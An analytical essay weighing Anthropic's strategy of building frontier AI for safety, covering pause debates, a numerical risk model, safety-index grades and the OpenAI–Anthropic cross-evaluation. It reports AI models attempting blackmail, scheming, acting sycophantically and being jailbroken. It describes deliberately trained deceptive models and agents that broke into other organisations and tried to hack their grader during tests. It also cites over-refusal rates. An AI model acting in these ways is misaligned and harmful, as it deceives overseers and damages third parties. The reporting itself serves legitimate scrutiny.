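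In his 21 October reply to Calvin, Amodei agreed that the last three items on the list, including the remark about second place, "could have been handled better". This nearly concedes that someone at the company made the remark, though the speaker may have meant a place among the leaders rather than first place. Amodei also wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Constantin turns this into a claim that the strategy works only at the frontier, which is stronger than what Amodei wrote. A company in second place is usually still at the frontier, so the remark about second place, taken literally, contradicts Amodei's footnote.

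Several critics think Anthropic is trying to win the AI race, regardless of what Amodei writes. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then go on to superintelligence. CA23 expects that lead to be under a month, which would leave little time for research. Amodei has said that Anthropic's Mythos models gave it a lead of several months earlier in 2026, but he was explaining how much of that lead the company had probably sacrificed by delaying their release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders accused Anthropic in November of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

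Winning the AI race matters only if a single system would be decisive. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, doubts that. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the columnist Parmy Olson quotes him as expecting bottlenecks that will take years to solve, rather than an "intelligence explosion" that leaves everyone else behind. If he is right, winning matters little, and a careful company has to do most of its good through its influence.

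### Whether someone will build it anyway

In 2023, Anthropic's evidence for its first premise was mostly about computing power. The amount used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and larger models had been predictably better. Training still cost far less than the Large Hadron Collider, so companies could spend much more. Anthropic expected roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next five years and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. This growth shows that companies can build powerful AI, but not that nobody could stop them.

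Amodei now calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first supports the claim that someone will build it anyway. The other two are reasons to want the technology, and they would still apply if every country agreed to stop. They are in tension with his answer at Davos in January, when he said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined. In a response to the November essay, Zvi interprets him as rejecting an American pause that China would not follow, and asks him to state plainly whether he would want one that included everybody.

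Opponents of the premise argue that restraint is possible if enough people work for it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* puts international coordination to stop the race to superintelligence ahead of any contest over who builds it. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), accepts that a company might reasonably take part in the race because it cannot stop the others. But he thinks such a company then has an even greater duty to do everything in its power to change those circumstances, and he complains that Amodei does not. Soares writes that Amodei changed the subject when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans.

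The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, gives the best reply on Anthropic's side. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which means that a company worried about catastrophe should quit and warn the world. Alexander also wants a global pause, preferably one lasting decades, and calls that Plan A. If it fails, he wants a Plan C, in which the leading companies that take alignment seriously stop together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would use their almost superintelligent models for alignment research, then release a system just before a more reckless company overtakes them. If the careful companies have already quit, nobody is left to carry out Plan C, and the race may go on without them.

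Alexander calls this plan dangerous, but he has a point that campaigners for a pause need a fallback. His reply also defends keeping the careful companies ahead, which is much closer to the argument for winning than to the race to the top. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly domineering plans for an American victory. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to have time to do good before the bad guys catch up, and every competitor can reason this way about itself.

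A company could also show restraint without quitting for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one frontier company unilaterally stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products. It would invite others to join, and resume training if nobody did. The company would lose some of its lead but stay in the field. Irving admits that it would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals were responding, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

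In February 2026 Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, as quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but a weak one to the pause proposed here, which would last a few weeks and end if nobody followed. The other companies are not wholly opposed to pausing. OpenAI representatives have said that they discussed it with Anthropic and Google, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). The first premise is probably true if it means that Anthropic's permanent exit would not stop the others, but it is a much weaker reason not to try a temporary halt. In Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab's near-halt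 led the other two to slow down.

### What safety research needs

In 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons for studying frontier models:

- Some serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by checking answers against written principles.
- Researchers need to see how problems and remedies change as models grow.
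- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

An experiment that Vox watched in 2023 shows why safety researchers need deep access to models. Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic set out to build a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to serve the user. They wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan suggested that training might easily destroy naive deception. Hubinger worried that a more sophisticated kind would survive, and that if the team failed to create it, they might simply not have tried hard enough. Researchers cannot settle such a question by chatting with a finished product. Anthropic noted in a 2023 footnote that studying a model's inner workings or retraining it takes more access than an ordinary customer gets.

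But the footnote shows only that researchers need the weights. Open weights let anyone inspect and retrain a model on their own computers, so researchers do not have to work for the company that trained it. Anthropic also planned to do some of its own research on weak models. Its early work on reverse-engineering language models succeeded on small ones. To study deception and other dangerous tendencies, it planned to deliberately train these tendencies into small models, but not into models capable of serious harm.

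A lab can also do research on a frontier model without selling it. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It could afford to do that once, but each new generation costs far more, and a company that never sold its models would struggle to pay for the next one.

Anthropic's better reply is that someone has to build discoveries into the systems people use, and in 2023 it argued that this takes an organisation with the right experience. The founders had worked on frontier models at OpenAI, so they did not leave for lack of access. They believed the research needed an institution that could train large models and would also put safety first. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could do part of this job, but Zvi complains that the labs are not keeping their promise to give evaluators full employee-like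 access, partly to protect trade secrets.

The second premise holds for some important research but not for a good deal of the rest. It also doesn't require a lab to be in first place. In 2023 Anthropic worried about careful researchers working only with systems "far behind the frontier". A lab a few months behind the leader could study models about as strong as the leader's had been a few months before. It would be late to notice problems that appeared only in the newest systems, and that delay could matter a great deal if progress became very fast.

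### Staying careful under pressure

Matuschak also complained that the 2023 statement never discussed incentives. He wrote that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all gain enormously from going faster, so a claim that they would hold back needed a long justification. The potential gains have grown since then. Even after giving away the pledged 80% of their shares, the founders would keep about $30 billion at the offer price, or a little over $4 billion each. The pledge doesn't entirely remove the incentive to go faster, since people who plan to give a fortune to charity also have reasons to want a larger one.

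The pressure from investors is real but hard to measure. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made its best-known safety promise, to pause if its models outran its safeguards, and $380 billion when it dropped the promise. The article does not claim a causal link, and the coincidence proves little, because the valuation was rising steeply the whole time. Kaplan gave TIME a more revealing explanation, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By the company's own account, then, rivals influenced the decision more than investors did. Anthropic's prospectus also warned buyers that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and investors still bought the shares.

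Staff with equity face the same temptation as the founders, but they can also act as a check, since many joined because of safety and can leave over it. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that Jacob Coxon resigned in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and later pledged to donate his equity. Another Anthropic researcher, Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried. He added that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026).

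That fear makes self-justification easy. Olson calls Anthropic's reasoning "unfalsifiable circular logic". If the company is ahead, it can do good by leading, and if it falls behind, it has to catch up before it can do good. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Zvi finds no explanation of how he would recognise that moment. Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed, and acknowledged that its work on AI might bias its forecasts. Its promise to stop would be much more credible if the company specified in advance which test results would make it do so.

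Amodei replies by pointing to decisions that he believes hurt the business and made AI safer. The list he gave Calvin includes the delay to Mythos and strict filters on biology questions. Futurism reports that Anthropic also put a $200 million Pentagon contract at risk by insisting that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. These examples carry some weight, though a company choosing its own evidence will naturally pick flattering cases. The fourth premise is also only comparative, so it can hold even if Anthropic gives in to pressure, provided its rivals give in more. Even CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, thinks its models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways.

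### How much speed-up the lab can afford

Some invented numbers show how the premises fit together. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful lab never exists. This is not an outlandish figure, since Olson reports that Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. With the lab, let the risk be 15% if it builds the decisive system. If another company builds it, let the risk be 19%, because the lab's example has made its rivals slightly safer. Give the lab a 30% chance of being the builder. Before counting any speed-up, the risk is

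0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 19% = 17.8%.

That is 2.2 percentage points below 20%. The lab helps only if its presence, by speeding up the field, adds less than 2.2 points.

Of those 2.2 points, 1.5 come from the chance that the lab builds the decisive system itself and 0.7 from its influence on rivals. With these numbers, winning is worth about twice as much as the race to the top. The two would be worth the same if the lab cut its rivals' risk by just over 2 points instead of 1. Amodei's argument needs roughly that much influence if it is not to depend on winning.

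| What changes | Risk if the lab builds it | Risk if a rival builds it | Lab's chance of building it | Speed-up the lab can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15% | 19% | 30% | 2.2 points |
| No influence on rivals | 15% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 points |
| Lab no safer than its rivals | 19% | 19% | 30% | 1.0 point |
| Lab twice as likely to build it | 15% | 19% | 60% | 3.4 points |
| Strong influence on rivals | 15% | 16% | 30% | 4.3 points |

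People in this debate disagree about nearly every column. Amodei calls the company's effects on its rivals "very strong", so he would presumably favour something like the last row. Matuschak's doubts about incentives and CA23's doubts about the lead are both reasons to raise the 15% toward 19%. Zvi thinks even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate", which would make all the risks high and the differences between companies small. If the risk were 79% if the lab built the system, and 80% if a rival built it or the lab didn't exist, a speed-up that added more than 0.3 points of risk would outweigh the lab's benefit.

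They also disagree about the speed-up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team to a race between two bitter rivals raises the risk by an eighth, from 67% to 75%. The same proportional increase on a 20% risk would add 2.5 points, slightly more than the lab's limit in the starting case. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the third team in that model is no more careful than the others, and they learn nothing from it.

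People who reject the first premise object instead that the calculation leaves out the option of stopping. Suppose a global pause would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, and a public halt by the lab would make such a pause 15 percentage points more likely. The halt would then lower the risk by 0.15 × 15, or 2.25 points, about as much as the lab achieves by competing without any speed-up. If the halt made a pause only 1 point more likely, it would lower the risk by 0.15 points. Alexander thinks some of the sacrifices campaigners demand would raise the chance of a pause only infinitesimally. Zvi writes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that quitting a major lab and raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's resignation post drew nearly 150 million views, which is good evidence that quitting gets attention but much weaker evidence that it makes a pause more likely.

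Zvi would not decide the matter by calculation. He considers it wrong in itself to build something that might kill everyone, and thinks anyone doing so needs an extremely good reason not to stop. Soares is not confident either way about whether a company may build a technology that threatens everyone's life because it expects to do so more safely than its competitors.

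## Whether the safety-focused lab behaves differently

Whatever one thinks of the ethics, Anthropic's case is much weaker if the company is no more careful than its competitors.

A company's safety practice can be judged by the policies it publishes, the effort it puts into safety, how its models behave in tests, and the incidents they cause. These kinds of evidence can conflict, since a company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it, or fund a lot of research that doesn't improve its models' behavior. Incidents probably matter most, but serious ones are rare and companies have reasons to keep quiet about them.

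Effort on safety is the hardest to compare. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. OpenAI or Google could say the same, and without figures for staff or computing power, nobody could tell which company was doing more.

### The AI Safety Index

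The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies. The panel includes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute. It also includes Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, where Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, works, so the panel is unlikely to be biased in Anthropic's favour.

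The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. The indicators include whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, whether it protects whistleblowers, and how it responds when its products hurt someone. Reviewers graded the domains they knew about and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, with an A worth 4 points and a C worth 2.

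| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

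Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 0.38 points, slightly more than the step from a C to a C+. Converting the letter grades back into points puts Anthropic ahead by roughly 1.0 in governance, 0.7 in current harms, 0.6 in information sharing and 0.4 in safety frameworks. Governance and information sharing account for about three fifths of the lead. The two companies have the same grades in the domains closest to the dangers Anthropic's founders worried about, which are risk assessment (testing for dangerous capabilities) and existential safety (plans and research for extreme risks).

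OpenAI is slightly ahead in risk assessment. Two reviewers thought it covered the widest range of risks. Reviewers also noted that Anthropic had no independent audit and little outside testing. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety. The Future of Life Institute published the grades with a comment from Krueger, who called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous".

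The gaps have changed since 2025, as shown by a comparison with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and its December edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Distance behind Anthropic, July 2025 | Distance behind Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
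| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 1.41 | 2.01 |

Anthropic's standing on safety did not change for a year, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta moved closer to it. Either a race to the top or regulation would produce that pattern. The institute notes that the companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. xAI moved further away, which neither explanation predicts.

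The smaller changes in the institute's grades probably don't mean much. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C when its score fell by 0.03. The 2026 edition also added two indicators, on major incidents and on military use.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B− between December and July, even though the company dropped its promise to pause in the same period. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, which seems to have counted for more than the dropped promise.

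The institute bases its grades mostly on what companies choose to reveal, and it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this information. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it.

Being candid can also make a company look worse. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to its internal use of new models, and it admitted that some of this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute presents this as a gap in OpenAI's practice, but the companies that didn't disclose this information may have done the same or worse.

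Mistral told the news agency AFP that the assessment framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing open weights, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That is a reasonable complaint about indicators designed for closed services, but Mistral should still publish a safety framework. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey.

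Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He said the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had refused to support autonomous weapons, but that refusal evidently still leaves room for a great deal of harm.

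### Promises to the White House

The index grades what companies do against what the reviewers think they should do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures companies against their own promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and three others made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, protecting unreleased weights, and reporting what their models can and cannot do.

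Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of them. OpenAI satisfied 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The average across all the companies scored was 16. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, so the one-indicator difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is too small to be meaningful.

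Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they tested for all the risks named in the commitments, and only those two had agreements to share information with the US government's AI safety institute. Anthropic was the only company to indicate that it had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal model weights. But Google, unlike Anthropic, got credit for empowering its trust and safety teams.

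Meta was one of eleven companies, out of sixteen, that scored zero on protecting model weights. The average score for that commitment was 17%. Wang and colleagues gave a point only when a company had published evidence, so some of the eleven may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. They also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

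A company's promises are easier to check if it discloses when it changes them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that Anthropic was the only developer to publish marked-up copies of its safety framework showing every edit, but that it did not publish one for its largest rewrite.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual filters, so the results apply to the models, not the products customers used.

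Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, used a version of Claude to play the user in more than a thousand long conversations, and had another copy of Claude score the tested models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Anthropic's Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as OpenAI's o3.

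Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, was a problem in every model except o3. In the worst cases, which were especially common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, models encouraged users who seemed delusional. Overall, Bowman and colleagues judged o3 to be as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better, but it refused harmless requests more often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate set of scenarios that Anthropic had to modify for the reasoning models, o3 attempted blackmail 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%.

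OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models and OpenAI's o3 all got a perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret. Claude did worse on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. OpenAI tried 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 disguises each, and the Claude models were most vulnerable when it rephrased a question to be about the past. After checking the results by hand, OpenAI attributed most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models to mistakes by its automatic grader.

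The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke invented facts. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more facts. OpenAI also looked for scheming, such as lying or deliberately underperforming, in 13 scenarios written by the evaluator Apollo Research. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports average scheming rates below 25% for every model. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 did best, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse.

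Models from the same company differed at least as much as the two companies did. On helping with misuse, OpenAI's o3 was closer to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 than to OpenAI's own GPT-4.1. A customer looking for the safer model in mid-2025 would have learned little from knowing which company made it.

Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic's test setup was unfamiliar to OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's grader mistook refusals for compliance more often with Claude, whose refusals were more nuanced, than with OpenAI's models. Using Claude as a judge is another worry. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic itself warned in a November 2026 paper that AI judges may prefer models from the same company. In the 2025 tests, however, Claude usually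 didn't know whose model it was judging, and it gave o3 good marks.

These models are now several generations old. Anthropic and OpenAI did best in the newer benchmark results behind the 2026 index. Reviewers cautioned that passing such benchmarks shows little more than "basic functionality". One reason for caution, according to Kumari's account of Anthropic's November paper, is that a model that refuses every question about suicide will get a good refusal score without being any safer for someone who needs help.

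### Models that broke into other organisations

The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the break-ins described at the start became public. KTVU's list shows that the four companies came to disclose them in different ways.

| Company | Date in 2026 | How it came to light | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face had detected an intrusion a week earlier | Its AI was responsible for an "unprecedented cyber incident" |
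| Anthropic | 30 July | Its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs | Claude had hacked three organisations, which it declined to name |
| Meta | 5 August | Not stated | A "misconfiguration" in a test by the security start-up Irregular had given its Muse model internet access |
| Google | 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal* made an inquiry | Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity abilities |

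OpenAI went public about a week after its victim noticed something wrong. Google went public about four months after the break-ins, and only after a newspaper asked. KTVU gives no dates for the Anthropic and Meta break-ins, so their delays are harder to judge.

Anthropic's disclosure was fairly good. It found its cases by searching its own records, and it said how many runs it had searched. But its announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, when every developer had good reason to check. Anthropic's staff also seem to have missed the break-ins when they happened, since it took a later search to find them.

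Anthropic and Google had the most victims, with three each. This count is a poor measure of safety because a company that looks harder will find more. If each of Anthropic's victims was harmed in only one run, the rate was one in 47,000 runs. A fair comparison would need the same figure for the other three companies, from tests of similar difficulty.

The severity of the incidents may be a better basis for comparison. In Amodei's account, the OpenAI incident involved a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their performance. He describes Anthropic's incidents as similar but less severe. Amodei runs a rival company, though he links to an investigation of the OpenAI incident by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He writes that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, and that every frontier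 developer should act as if it had happened to them.

The research lab Transluce reported on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said the tactics matched earlier activity it had traced to the company. On the same day, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as a safety-focused lab would have wanted to do.

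### Kind, degree or disclosure

If Anthropic differed from its rivals in kind, it would avoid some type of failure that they suffer or take some important precaution that none of them takes. The break-ins are strong evidence against the first possibility, and the only candidates for the second are modest ones, such as the marked-up safety frameworks. The index also places OpenAI closer to Anthropic than to Meta, which fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic stands apart from the rest of the industry.

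The evidence better fits a difference in degree. Anthropic is somewhat ahead of OpenAI, and further ahead of Google and Meta. Much of its lead over OpenAI comes from what it publishes and how it governs itself. Disclosure is valuable because outsiders can't correct problems they don't know about. Reviewers also marked OpenAI down over lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths and self-harm, although ChatGPT has more users, so it would probably have more such cases even if the two companies' models were equally safe.

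A narrow gap is consistent with a race to the top, because rivals that copied Anthropic's practices would come to resemble it. The same scores could also mean that Anthropic was never very different. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing who adopted each practice first and why the others followed.

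## The objection that a safety-focused rival speeds up the race

Even if rivals copied many of Anthropic's safety practices, Anthropic's existence could still leave the world worse off. Another strong competitor may bring dangerous capabilities sooner, which leaves alignment researchers, security teams and legislators less time to prepare. Rivals who fear falling behind release their own models earlier. Methods spread as staff change jobs and as competitors learn from each successful product what is possible. The new company also attracts money and talented people, some of whom would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI.

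*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but thinks their example gives everyone else an excuse: "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk seem unlikely to have needed that excuse, but some engineers with qualms would probably join only a company that shares their fears.

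Amodei concedes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. He thinks the company has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record validates the strategy. The dispute is therefore about how much Anthropic has sped up the field. A lab that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2.2 percentage points does net harm if the speed-up it causes adds more risk than that.

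A company's lead over its closest rival roughly measures its direct effect on the pace of the race. If Anthropic had never existed and nothing else had changed, the most capable model at any date would be the best one a rival had by then. When Anthropic is behind, its direct effect is therefore zero. It may still make rivals hurry, but detecting that requires knowing why they acted when they did.

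### Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

Anthropic trained its first chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It wrote in its 2023 statement of strategy that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Even then, it expanded access slowly. Vox reported that the first Claude was available only to users Anthropic had approved, and the general public got access with Claude 2 in July 2023.

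This restraint did not stop OpenAI from hurrying. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that, a year earlier, OpenAI managers had told staff to launch a chatbot quickly after word spread inside the company that Anthropic was developing one. The staff added a chat window to an existing model, GPT-3.5, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Kevin Roose, then at the *New York Times*, had given a similar account in February 2023 without singling out Anthropic. He reported that some executives worried that rivals would upstage them with chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and that they also wanted user feedback to improve GPT-4.

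This is the best evidence that Anthropic's existence hurried a rival, even though Anthropic was holding Claude back at the time. OpenAI's managers had apparently heard that Claude existed, but couldn't know how long Anthropic would wait. The same problem arises in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where a firm's restraint does little to reassure its rival if the rival can't see it.

Going by the reports, the rush brought a public OpenAI chatbot forward by roughly three and a half months. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with chatbots for trying it out, and GPT-4 appeared on 14 March. Concern about Anthropic could account for none, some or all of that speedup, since OpenAI had other rivals to worry about. Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not released widely, and Character AI had opened its own to the public in September 2022.

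Google's reaction is easier to trace. Its managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 and announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Anthropic did not put Claude on general sale until March, so Google was responding to ChatGPT. Anthropic contributed to Google's rush only to the extent that it had contributed to OpenAI's.

Hao goes further in her 2025 book on OpenAI, *Empire of AI*. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Hao concludes that no other company or investor was ready to spend unlimited sums on larger language models until ChatGPT showed that such models could make money. Amodei had led the work on GPT-3, and if Hao is right, OpenAI accelerated the field by much more than a few months.

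That is a serious criticism of Anthropic's founders. It also weakens their premise that someone would have built powerful AI anyway, at least on a similar schedule. But they did that work as OpenAI employees, and GPT-3 would have existed whether or not they later founded Anthropic.

### Claude 3 and the disputed promise

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 and announced that its largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Some people in AI safety were angry because they believed Anthropic had promised not to release a model that outperformed its rivals' models. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said he had understood from Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 had left a similar impression, that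 Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research but offer the public only second-best ones and wait for someone else to release better ones first.

Nobody in the dispute produced a written promise in those terms. The closest public text was a 2023 statement in which Anthropic said it did not wish to speed up capabilities progress and so generally did not publish that kind of research. Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, has since described the early strategy in much the same way as Moskovitz and Branwen. He writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company first doubted whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to consider pushing it forward desirable. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, after Claude 3, so he presumably knows the early part from colleagues. Still, three people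 with different interests remember or describe roughly the same policy, so Anthropic probably did give that impression, even if it never made a binding commitment.

Judging by benchmark scores, Claude 3's direct effect on the pace of the race was small. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The gap was much larger on a set of graduate-level science questions, at 50.4% against 35.7%. But Anthropic was comparing its new model with scores from a year-old one, and acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo.

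The best-documented rush of that spring involved Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's developer conference in May, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days to finish their tests in time. A release like Claude 3 could have the same effect. A developer that wants to launch three months early can't easily shorten the main training run, so it is likely to cut testing or polish. But nobody has shown that OpenAI cut its testing in 2024 because of Anthropic.

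### Coding agents and AI-led research

Anthropic's influence on the pace of AI is easier to see from 2025 onwards. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, a command-line tool that lets the model write and run software with little supervision. OpenAI followed with a similar tool in April and Google in June. All three companies had already been working on AI for programming, so Claude Code may have influenced the form of its rivals' tools more than their decision to work in this area.

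METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. At the end of 2024, the best available model, OpenAI's o1, managed 41 minutes. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max led with 2 hours 53 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 then took the record with about 4 hours 49 minutes.

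Both of the earlier records were OpenAI's, so they show how fast OpenAI was moving. At that rate, its models would have needed a little over four months to get from 2 hours 53 minutes to Anthropic's figure. That is a fair first guess at how much sooner this capability arrived because of Anthropic, but it is shaky. METR had only 14 samples, and when it required success 80% of the time, Opus 4.5 managed just 27 minutes, about the same as older models, so Anthropic had no meaningful lead by that standard. The guess also depends on OpenAI moving just as fast with one fewer rival, which critics of Anthropic doubt.

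Money may matter more than any single launch. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so Anthropic's rising share raised the combined growth rate.

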